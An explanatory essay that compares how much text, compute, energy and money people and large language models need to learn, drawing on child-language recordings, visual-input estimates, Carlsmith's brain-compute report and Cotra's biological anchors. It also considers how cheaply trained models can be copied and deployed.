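# How Much Data and Training People and AI Models Need, and What Follows from Copying a Trained Model

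## What is being compared: learning, training and copying

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from far more text than any person reads or hears in a lifetime. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the difference at three to five orders of magnitude, or 1,000 to 100,000 times. But a trained model is a computer file that its owner can copy in minutes, and every copy has all the skills of the original. Each new doctor or bookkeeper has to be taught from infancy, which takes twenty years or more. People seem to need much less effort to learn something once, but producing the thousandth competent worker may well take less effort when that worker is a copied model.

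### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. To measure it, researchers choose a task and a level of error, then count the examples, n, that the learner needs before its error on new cases falls below that level. Theorists also set a degree of confidence, because an unlucky draw of examples can mislead any learner. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) compares two learning algorithms by the smallest number of examples each needs to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that its error is at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

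A card game shows how much hangs on the details. Each card has or lacks ten features (a red border, a star and so on), and a hidden rule decides which cards win. One player knows in advance that the rule turns on a single feature, which leaves 20 possible rules: for each feature, either the cards with it win or the cards without it do. Another player knows only that the rule treats each feature as required, forbidden or irrelevant, which leaves 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Suppose that both keep only the rules that fit every card so far. A standard result of PAC theory then guarantees them an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, once they have seen

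n ≥ (1/ε) · ln(|H| / δ)

cards, where |H| is the number of rules the player began with. For an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the first player needs 153 cards and the second 312. For an error of 1%, the figures rise to 761 and 1,560. The cards and the hidden rule can be identical in all four cases.

A learner's prior is what it assumes or knows before it sees the data. *Predicting the expected behavior of agents that learn about agents* explains that earlier knowledge eliminates impossible rules, which reduces |H| in the formula and therefore n. This helps only if the prior is right. If the winning cards need both a star and a red border, the player who expects a single feature will never find the rule, however many cards they see.

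These figures are loose worst-case guarantees. If each feature appears at random on half the cards, the first player has a 99% chance of identifying the rule within eleven cards. The guarantees are also loose for real networks. LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, gets its error on new digits below 1% after training on 60,000 examples, whereas according to *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) the general upper bound would require millions or billions. The formula identifies the quantities that matter, but only experiments can establish how many examples a given learner needs.

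Prior knowledge complicates comparisons between people and machines. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill by itself is poor evidence of an ability to learn, because a developer can produce any level of skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or by supplying unlimited training data. A fair test has to control for both. A report that a person learned a game in ten minutes and a machine in ten years should therefore also state what prior knowledge each started with.

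Compute efficiency measures how few arithmetic operations a learner needs to reach a given level. Developers measure the size of a training run by counting these operations, or FLOP. Compute efficiency differs from data efficiency because a learner can go over the same examples repeatedly, which adds operations but no data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) allowed their models only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computation. (A token, the unit of text a language model reads, averages about three quarters of an English word.) They repeated the text, enlarged the models, tuned the training to prevent rote memorization and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that the usual training method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, however, Qin, Hamidieh and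 Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that the benefit of repeating or paraphrasing a fixed body of text levels off. Still, how much data a model needs is partly its developer's choice, and developers had little reason to use less text while fresh text was plentiful and computation was scarce.

### How a language model is made and used

A language model is essentially a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text as tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

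Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model predicts each successive token in a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), training maximizes the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the text, where xₜ is the token at position t. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative of the average log probability per token, so a lower loss means better prediction. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the model's size and the amount of training data.

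Few developers publish their whole training process. One exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six models with open weights, which anyone may download and run. The largest model has about 379 billion weights. Pretraining it on 15.1 trillion tokens took most of the computation. A middle stage with the same objective added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material, including long documents.

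A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Developers address this with two further kinds of training. In fine-tuning, the developer keeps adjusting the weights using a smaller collection of worked examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. The examples may come from human experts or from another model, and training on another model's outputs is called distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the results, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The K2 Team trained separate versions of its largest model in five areas, including web search and scientific reasoning, then merged them and finished with more fine-tuning, all in 13.3 days.

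Reinforcement learning also makes examples harder to count. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay of June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that a student may work a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model produce hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. The count can differ by a factor of a thousand depending on whether n is the number of problems or the number of attempts.

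Training produces a weights file, a list of numbers that is separate from the training text and does nothing until a program loads it. The largest K2 model's file holds 379 billion numbers at two bytes each, for a total of 758 gigabytes. The smallest K2 model, designed for phones, has a file of 2.2 gigabytes.

Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The program loads the weights into the memory of one or more GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, and generates text one token at a time, doing a new round of calculation for each. Each running session is a copy, or instance, of the model, but many instances can share a single set of weights in memory.

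An instance can also learn a task from material in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Samuel Knoche's 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the example of a model that reads the documentation for an unfamiliar programming interface once and then uses the interface correctly. Measured by n, this is very efficient learning, though it comes after trillions of tokens of pretraining. It is also temporary, because the next session starts from the same weights and lacks the material unless somebody saved it and supplies it again.

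### The human sequence

A person starts with a genome of roughly 3 billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is about 750 megabytes, a thousandth the size of the largest K2 file, and only part of it relates to the brain. Patel infers that the genome cannot contain anything like a set of pretrained weights. In his view, evolution supplied the learner's design, including the signals that determine what it learns from, and the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

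That leaves room for some inborn knowledge. Chollet follows a theory in developmental psychology that infants are born with rudimentary assumptions about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and space, though he grants that psychologists have not settled the list. He treats this knowledge as a head start that a fair test should give to both people and machines. But he counts inborn strategies for learning as part of the intelligence that the test is supposed to measure. Much of the disagreement over the data gap is about whether evolution mainly provided knowledge or learning strategies.

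Tenenbaum (2026) argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that children build working models of the physical world and of other people's aims well before they can talk, and that these models help them learn language so quickly. Language then lets them learn what others have found out, and reading and writing speed up their learning further. Schooling builds on that, and practice in a particular job comes last and is often short. In Patel's example, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Knoche replies that those hours are fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining.

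Human development roughly corresponds to pretraining, and practice on the job to fine-tuning. But people go on learning while they work, whereas a model's weights stay fixed until its developer trains it again, and this difference matters for copying. Copying also happens at different stages. Parents pass on a genome that is set before any learning happens, so each child has to acquire the rest anew, whereas a developer copies the weights after training, so each copy starts with what the model has learned.

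### Three costs that "copying" can mean

The claim that AI workers cost nothing to copy is true of the file containing the model's weights. Copying it takes storage and a network connection, and at ten gigabits a second the largest K2 file would arrive in about ten minutes. The marginal cost (the cost of one more copy) is close to zero, regardless of what the training cost.

Each running instance of a model occupies hardware and uses electricity for as long as it works, and twice as many instances, equally busy, do about twice as much arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while an instance needs only a few dozen. Knoche writes that a second instance costs "just the compute to run it". That is little compared with the cost of training, but a few dozen GPUs are still expensive.

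Adapting an instance to a particular job also costs money, partly for further training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a coding model started with an existing general model, Kimi K2.5, and gave it additional pretraining, mostly on code, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. Patel estimates that each skill a developer wants to add takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes. This can be expensive, but the developer pays for it once per skill, and the improved weights are as cheap to copy as the old ones.

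The other part is local knowledge, such as a bookkeeper's knowledge of which supplier always invoices late and why one column of the firm's accounts is never used. Someone has to write such things down or give the instance access to records that contain them, and the instance has to process them again in later sessions. This work grows with the number of different jobs. A thousand instances that sort the same kind of form need adapting only once, but if each works in a different office, each needs its own local knowledge, much as a new employee would.

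### Three readings of the gap

One interpretation is that people have an ability to learn that present machines lack. Patel holds that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", so enlarging current models would never reduce their need for data to the human level. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland gave people and fine-tuned language models the same unfamiliar material and found that the people generalized from it while the models largely failed to.

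Knoche attributes most of the gap between people and neural networks to an unfair comparison, because a person brings innate abilities and years of experience to a new task, while a network often starts with random weights. He writes that sample efficiency is "poorly defined without a specification of priors", because the same network can appear to learn very inefficiently when trained from scratch and quickly when adapted from a strong pretrained model.

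The gap may also be real but matter little, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every copy. Epoch AI calls this argument "train-once-deploy-many". Patel thinks people learn in a way machines do not, but he also accepts this argument, since developers can afford to train models very wastefully when they spread the cost over billions of sessions.

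## Counting the data a child and a model receive

All three readings largely assume that the estimated size of the gap is right. The figures for models come from developers, who know how much text they used. Those for people come mostly from recordings of small children, and the figures for twelve-year-olds and adults are extrapolations.

### What children hear

Researchers put a small recorder in the front pocket of a child's clothes and leave it running all day. Software then sorts the sound into adult speech, the child's own voice, television and so on. One widely used system, LENA (Language Environment Analysis), estimates the number of adult words from the consonants and vowels it detects, without recognizing the words. In 70 hours of recordings that people also transcribed, its counts were 2% too low on average. It cannot distinguish an adult talking to the child from one talking on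 the telephone, and it leaves out television and overlapping voices.

Families around Denver made 3,213 usable recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months between 2006 and 2009. The children, from 329 families, heard an average of about 12,700 adult words in a twelve-hour day, and this number did not rise with age after the first few months. That is 4.6 million words a year and, if the rate holds, 60 million by age 13. The count varies widely between homes. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports an average of 17,267 words a day for 84 two-year-olds, but one child heard 4,228 and another 34,418.

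The usual estimate is that a child receives 100 million words by age 13. *The BabyLM Challenge*, in The Transmitter, uses this figure to describe a contest in which researchers train language models on no more than that much text. It equals about 21,000 words a day, which seems reasonable if it includes reading, television and other children's talk. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* assumes a higher rate of 3,600 words an hour for eight hours a day, which gives 42 million words between the ages of one and five. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, and gets about 200 million tokens by adulthood.

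Frank prefers to give upper and lower bounds on the number of words a child receives. A child surrounded by talk hears up to a million words a month, and one who later reads two or three books a week may have heard or read 400 million words by age 20. A child in a home with little talk may hear only 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five.

Sample efficiency concerns how little data a learner can manage with, so the low counts matter more than the averages. In some societies adults hardly talk to babies. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, studied Tseltal Maya families in southern Mexico, where mothers carry infants on their backs through the day. Each hour, Tseltal children under three hear 3.63 minutes of speech directed at them and 21 minutes directed at other people. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* gives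 a similar 3.9 minutes for Shipibo-Konibo children, and *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* cites about one minute for Tsimane' infants in Bolivia.

Foushee and Srinivasan showed 21 Tseltal infants, about eleven months old on average, pairs of pictures such as a baby and some corn. The infant's caregiver heard a prompt through headphones and named one of the two. For all eight pairs of words, the infants tended to look more at a picture when the caregiver named it. In a second experiment, they also recognized the respectful terms Tseltal adults use to greet one another. Nobody greets babies with these terms, so the infants must have learned them by overhearing them.

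This makes it hard to say how much language a Tseltal child receives. At 150 words a minute, a common speed for adult conversation, 3.63 minutes comes to about 540 words an hour, half the Denver rate. But the Denver count includes overheard speech. Including it in the Tseltal count raises that figure to about 3,700 words an hour, more than three times the Denver rate. The conversion is rough because the two methods do not measure exactly the same thing. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* cites an estimate that infants receive from a few hours to several thousand hours of speech a year, depending on what counts as input. Estimates of what a child hears can therefore depend more on which speech researchers count than on how accurately they record it.

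### What models read, and the ratio

Many companies don't disclose the size of their training sets, but developers of open-weight models often do. Knoche lists 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion. Xiaomi gives 48 trillion for its MiMo-V2.5, though that total seems to include images and sound as well as text.

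The table gives the size of two of these corpora as a multiple of the human estimates, assuming three quarters of a word per token. That rate holds for English but is only approximate for code and other languages.

| Learner | Words met so far | In tokens | Llama 3.1 (15 trillion tokens) | Qwen 3 (36 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little talk | 6 million | 8 million | 1,900,000 times as much | 4,500,000 times as much |
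| Typical thirteen-year-old | 100 million | 133 million | 113,000 | 270,000 |
| Adult, on Patel's estimate | 150 million | 200 million | 75,000 | 180,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a great deal | 400 million | 533 million | 28,000 | 68,000 |

Frank's range of three to five orders of magnitude came from models trained on 0.5 to 3.6 trillion tokens. With the same human figures, the range for Qwen 3 is nearly five to more than six and a half orders of magnitude. A child would have to hear about 66,000 words a second, day and night, to match Qwen 3's training data by age 13. Patel puts frontier corpora at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and describes the difference as "close to a million fold". If a person receives 200 million tokens, a corpus of 10 trillion is 50,000 times as large, and a million-fold difference would require 200 trillion, about four times Xiaomi's total.

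### What children see

Children also look at things, and a word usually reaches them together with a view of what it refers to. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, made this point in a 2024 lecture at Harvard with a calculation that has become well known. Two optic nerves have about 2 million fibers between them. LeCun took each to carry 10 bytes a second and a four-year-old to have been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

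2,000,000 fibers × 10 bytes per second × 57,600,000 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is 1.15 petabytes, or 1,150 terabytes. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each takes up 20 terabytes, so by age four the child has received more than 50 times as much data through the eyes alone. If the child's total triples by age 12, the ratio rises to about 170.

Knoche thinks the rate per fiber is eight times too high. In 2006 Koch and colleagues measured the signals that cells in guinea-pig retinas send toward the brain, and estimated from them that a human retina with about a million such cells transmits some 10 million bits a second. That is 10 bits per fiber, where LeCun had assumed 10 bytes, or 80 bits. The two eyes also see much the same scene, so Knoche multiplies one eye's output by 1.2 instead of 2. With 200 million waking seconds by age 12, the sum becomes

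1,000,000 fibers × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 200,000,000 seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 300 terabytes. On the text side Knoche uses a newer corpus of 40 trillion tokens but counts only 4 bits for each. A token averages four characters, and each character adds roughly one bit that a good reader could not have predicted. The text then comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the ratio falls from about 170 to about 15.

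LeCun's text also came to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, because he counted a quarter as many tokens at 16 bits each, so the ratio fell only because the visual estimate did. If Knoche had kept 16 bits per token, the ratio would be about 4. Counting 4 bits per token removes the predictable part of the text, while the visual figure still includes a great deal that is predictable, such as the same bedroom ceiling every morning. The retina compresses its signal to some extent, but Knoche grants that it does not remove repetition over longer periods. A ratio of 15 is therefore probably too high for sight alone, even if the guinea-pig figures apply to people. A full comparison would also have to add the images that many current models train on to the model's total.

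Patel converts the senses into tokens and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, perhaps a hundredth of a large corpus or much less. At 4 bits a token, Knoche's visual data would come to 600 trillion tokens. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more because there is no agreed way to convert a second of sight into an amount of text. The visual count shows that a child's total input is not necessarily small just because the child has heard few words, but it does not measure how much of that input helps a child learn language or reason.

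### People who cannot see or hear

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to Knoche's essay that if the large amount of visual data people receive explained why they learn language from so few words, people born blind should have great difficulty. He estimates, without having checked the figures, that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual and that sight and hearing together account for more than 99.5%. Yet he says people born blind, and deafblind people, are "basically just as smart and competent" as others, except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

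The strength of this point depends on how much data the other senses carry. By Byrnes's percentages, which are guesses, a child born blind receives about a hundredth of the usual input. Since Knoche estimates the usual input at fifteen times the text corpus, the blind child would receive less data than the corpus contains. But Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position together roughly double the total, so a blind child would lose only half the input and still take in more bits than the corpus contains.

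Deafblind people would be a harder case for Knoche, but neither Byrnes nor Patel cites any studies of them, and deafblind people vary widely in how much they can see and hear. Helen Keller, for example, had sight and hearing until she was 19 months old. The evidence from blind people is stronger, and it shows that general intelligence does not require a vast stream of images. But blind people still handle objects, move around and talk with people who answer them, none of which a text corpus offers. A modest amount of the right kind of experience may be enough. That would count against LeCun's argument from sheer quantity, but not against the idea that children learn words more easily because they already know the things the words refer to.

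### Evolution as training

The gap also shrinks if evolution counts as part of a person's training. The argument is that hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the newborn brain, so comparing it with a network that starts from random weights is unfair.

The genome's size, about 750 megabytes, limits how far this can go. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which counts a full byte per base pair instead of the two bits needed.) Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 5.6 terabytes, about 7,500 times the size of the genome. The genome also has to encode the rest of the body, and it is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. Knoche puts these at around 150 trillion, or 25,000 for every bit of the genome.

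The genome is too small to hold as many weights as a frontier model, but it could still encode inherited knowledge. At four bits per weight, its 750 megabytes would hold about 1.5 billion weights, enough for a small language model, and a short rule can specify a very large structure. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals can do so much soon after birth because the genome encodes compact rules for wiring the brain, and selection has favored rules that produce useful circuits with little learning. Adam Marblestone, another neuroscientist, argued in an interview with Patel that evolution's more important product was the brain's loss functions, the internal signals that determine what it learns to do better.

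Such signals can take up little space. Knoche's best example is curiosity. In some video games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, points are so rare that a program making random moves almost never scores. A program named Agent57, which also received a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a set of Atari titles. A reward for novelty is simple to write down, but Knoche suspects that the more particular human drives are not, and that developers would have to use computation to recreate them.

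The genome might also specify a better learning rule than backpropagation, the standard method of working out how to adjust each weight in a model. Knoche doubts it, because the biologically plausible alternatives devised so far do not outperform backpropagation when training large models. Byrnes attributes most of the gap to a learning method that nobody has yet discovered. The genome's size doesn't show who is right, since either kind of method might fit in a few megabytes.

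Evolution contributes to learning, but its contribution is hard to count as data. The wiring rules and rewards it supplies change how much a learner gets from each example, and they can't sensibly be expressed as extra words heard. The computation evolution used to find those rules and rewards is a separate matter.

Patel also points out that a head start from evolution cannot explain why a model needs so much training for each later skill. If pretraining on trillions of tokens only made up for evolution, a pretrained model should learn a new programming language about as easily as an educated person, who doesn't need hundreds of teachers. Yet developers still hire hundreds of experts to teach models. This is his best argument against counting evolution as training, though it applies mainly to learning that changes the weights and much less to in-context learning.

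### Breadth

A thirteen-year-old who has encountered 100 million words speaks one or two languages and knows some school subjects and a neighborhood. DeepSeek's corpus contains mathematics, computer code, web pages and scientific papers, and its developers enlarged the multilingual part to capture little-known facts about different cultures. No person learns all of that, so dividing the model's total by the child's overstates how much more text the model needs than a child does to learn any one thing.

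It is difficult to say how much of the gap in data efficiency the model's broader knowledge explains. Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens are about 27 trillion words, as many as 68,000 of Frank's heavy readers together have encountered by age 20. If the model knew as much as 68,000 such people with no knowledge in common, it would be learning from text as efficiently as they do, but real people share most of what they know. If it knew as much as 1,000 people with entirely separate educations, its disadvantage would still be 68-fold. No one has measured how many such people the model's knowledge equals, and the answer would depend on how one counted knowledge. Breadth could plausibly account for two or three of the gap's five or six orders of magnitude, but the model would need an extraordinary range of knowledge for breadth to account for all of them.

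Frank also notes that researchers test children and models on different things. Children usually get simple tasks with plenty of help from the experimenter, while models get long written problems. A measure of sample efficiency must count the data a learner needs to reach a set level of performance, but these tallies record only what a learner had received by a certain birthday or by the end of a training run. Frank expected a gap to remain under fairer tests, because adults in 2023 could pass most of the tests that researchers set for language models after meeting only a tiny fraction of the text. Most adults would fail many of the tests now in use, so that comparison no longer matches learners at the same level of performance either.

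A word count also treats all words alike. Much of what a young child hears is part of an exchange, in which an adult simplifies the language and responds to what the child has just said or done. Frank lists this as a possible reason why children can learn from so few words, alongside inborn knowledge and the senses. Studies of hearing children with deaf parents offer some support, as they suggest that mere exposure to speech is not enough. But the Tseltal infants learned greetings that nobody had ever addressed to them, so a child can pick up some words without taking part in the conversation.

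## Counting compute, energy and money: twenty years of a person against a training run

Learning also takes energy, computation and money, and on these measures the gap between people and models is much smaller than it is for text. In February 2026 an interviewer in New Delhi asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about the electricity that ChatGPT uses. Altman replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", counting twenty years of life and all the food eaten in that time. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who had to learn to escape predators and work out science. Altman thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question, and he said AI had "probably" already caught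 up on that measure.

Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* answered the argument about evolution with "Aliens didn't provide the blueprints for ENIAC", referring to one of the first electronic computers. People designed the machines and wrote the text that models learn from, so if human evolution counts toward what it takes to educate a person, it also counts toward what it takes to train a model. Everyone alive also shares that evolutionary history, much as all copies of a model share one training run. The calculations below therefore leave evolution out for both people and models.

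Other critics objected to the comparison itself. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, did not want technology equated with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. Kritik Bakis' *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026) objected to the phrase "train a human" and noted that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had drawn a similar analogy a week earlier. A columnist in The Irish Times (2026) found the argument about energy fairly banal but the view of people behind it troubling. These objections don't change the arithmetic, but they affect what should be counted on the human side.

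### Energy

A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day supplies 2.3 kilowatt-hours. Over twenty years that comes to about 17,000 kilowatt-hours, or 17 megawatt-hours (MWh). The brain alone runs on about 20 watts and uses 3.5 MWh in the same period.

For the model, take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about the size of a large run today. Nvidia's H100, a common GPU for training, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws 700 watts at full load. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, to 1,400 watts. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from one another, and Meta reported reaching about 40% of the peak rate when it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model. The run then needs

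10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds × 1,400 watts = 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules ≈ 97 gigawatt-hours

Meta's own records lead to a similar estimate. That Llama model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30.8 million GPU-hours to train. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 114 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Newer chips do more operations per joule, so a run on 2026 hardware probably needs less energy.

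At 97 GWh, the run uses as much energy as 5,700 people get from food in twenty years, or as much as 28,000 brains use in that time. But raising a child takes much more energy than the food contains, including fuel to grow the food and heat for the child's home and school. The average American uses roughly 80 MWh of energy a year in all forms, or 1,600 MWh in twenty years, and by that count the run uses only as much as about 60 people. That average overstates what a child needs, because it includes a share of every factory and airliner in the country. The model's total is also incomplete, because it omits the energy used to make the chips, run earlier experiments and generate the electricity.

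Altman's claim about answering questions is easier to check. In June 2025 he said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in about a minute, and a whole body in 13 seconds. If the figure is right, a model uses less energy than a person on any typical question that takes the person more than about a minute. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that the figure predates GPT-5 and that consumption varies with the task. A model that works on a program for an hour uses far more than one that answers a short question. A person's brain also uses its 20 watts whether or not the person is answering a question, so handing the question to a model adds to the total energy used, even when the model uses less than the person would.

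At 0.34 watt-hours each, about 290 billion answers use as much energy as the training run. OpenAI reported 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025. At that rate, answering prompts would use as much energy as training in about four months.

### Compute

Nobody can directly count how many operations a brain performs, because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, instead asked how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain does, given the right software. He wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

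The method he trusted most starts from the brain's parts. Neurons signal to each other with electrical spikes, which pass through connections called synapses. Spikes cross the brain's synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each crossing, it must do 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

Carlsmith checked this against other approaches. One takes a part of the nervous system that machines can already imitate to some extent, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. He gave this approach less weight because it is unclear how fully the machines reproduce what the tissue does. Another uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent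 of at most that many operations a second.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ below 10%. He also warned that the science is "very far from settled" and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low figures.

Twenty years is 630 million seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, or roughly 10²⁴. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's speed gives totals from 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

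Developers seldom disclose how much compute they use to train their models, but in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a record of the company's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably took more, which is compatible with Kaplan's statement about "most" models.

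A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 160 times the brain's twenty-year total. The ratio could be anywhere from 1.6, using Carlsmith's high figure for the brain, to 16,000, using his low one. Even the largest of these ratios is smaller than the gap in text between the model and the person.

The run uses 28,000 times as much energy as a brain but, on the central estimate, only 160 times as many operations. The rest of the energy gap comes from hardware, since a brain performs 175 times as many operations per joule. More efficient chips could narrow that difference without any change in how models learn.

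People also do much more computation per word than models do. If a person receives 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, the brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per token. A model that spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a corpus the size of Qwen 3's performs about 3 × 10¹² per token, a thousandth as many. Most of the brain's work has nothing to do with language, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the extra computation may be part of the reason people need so little text.

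### Forecasting AI from the brain

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimate in 2020 to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a method that became known as biological anchors, she estimated the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, then when somebody could afford that much, allowing for better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets. Epoch AI explains that she estimated the compute by treating the human brain as a "proof of concept", reasoning that whatever computation had "trained" it must be enough to train a general intelligence.

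But it isn't clear what counts as the brain's training, and Cotra considered six possibilities. The lowest, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared, which she put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. For the other four, she started from the size of the brain or the genome and estimated how much training a network of comparable size would need. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%, and reserved another 10% for the chance that all six were much too low.

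The anchors implied widely different dates. OpenAI had already used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, so a brain's lifetime of computation was almost affordable when Cotra wrote. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wrote in a summary on the blog Cold Takes that the amount in the evolution anchor would probably become affordable within the century. Cotra combined all six anchors into a median date of around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

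Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Because machines reach their results by different means, he thought the amount of a resource that biology used was almost useless for predicting how much they would need. Others doubted that the evolution anchor was even a safe upper limit, because it counts the operations inside animals' nervous systems, but rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating their environment.

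Karnofsky thought Cotra's report was the most informative forecast available, with some caveats. In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed its record in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and called it "incredibly prescient" in many ways. Cotra had expected larger models and more compute to keep producing better AI, and she was mostly right where her contemporaries disputed her assumptions. But Alexander wrote that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and that most current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

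Much of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two or three years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over six years, the slower rate cuts the requirement about fivefold and the faster one about 500-fold. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have largely settled the answer in advance, and that with a faster rate for algorithms, another input would have been changed to keep the date respectable. That can't be tested now, but a forecast with so many adjustable inputs is open to such pressure.

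Google's PaLM passed the lifetime figure in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and did not transform the world, so a brain's worth of computation was not enough with that year's methods. This fits the view that people learn in a better way, but it also fits Yudkowsky's view that the brain's computation and the computation needed to train a model have little to do with each other. The evolution anchor looks even less useful as a guide. Training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP use a thousand trillion times less computation, yet they produce models that can do a good deal of professional work. Developers did not have to repeat evolution's search because they could start from text written by people, whom evolution had already produced.

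### Money

In 2022 the Brookings Institution estimated that a middle-income American couple would spend about $310,000 to raise a child to age 17. Thirteen years of public school, at roughly $16,000 a year, add $208,000, and four years at a state university add about $120,000 with living costs. The total is close to $640,000. It leaves out the parents' unpaid time and the earnings they give up, which for many families would be the largest item.

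The training run takes 69 million GPU-hours, which costs about $174 million at a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. Nesov guesses about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute for some of Anthropic's mid-sized models, which is consistent with this because that many chips would finish the run in about four months.

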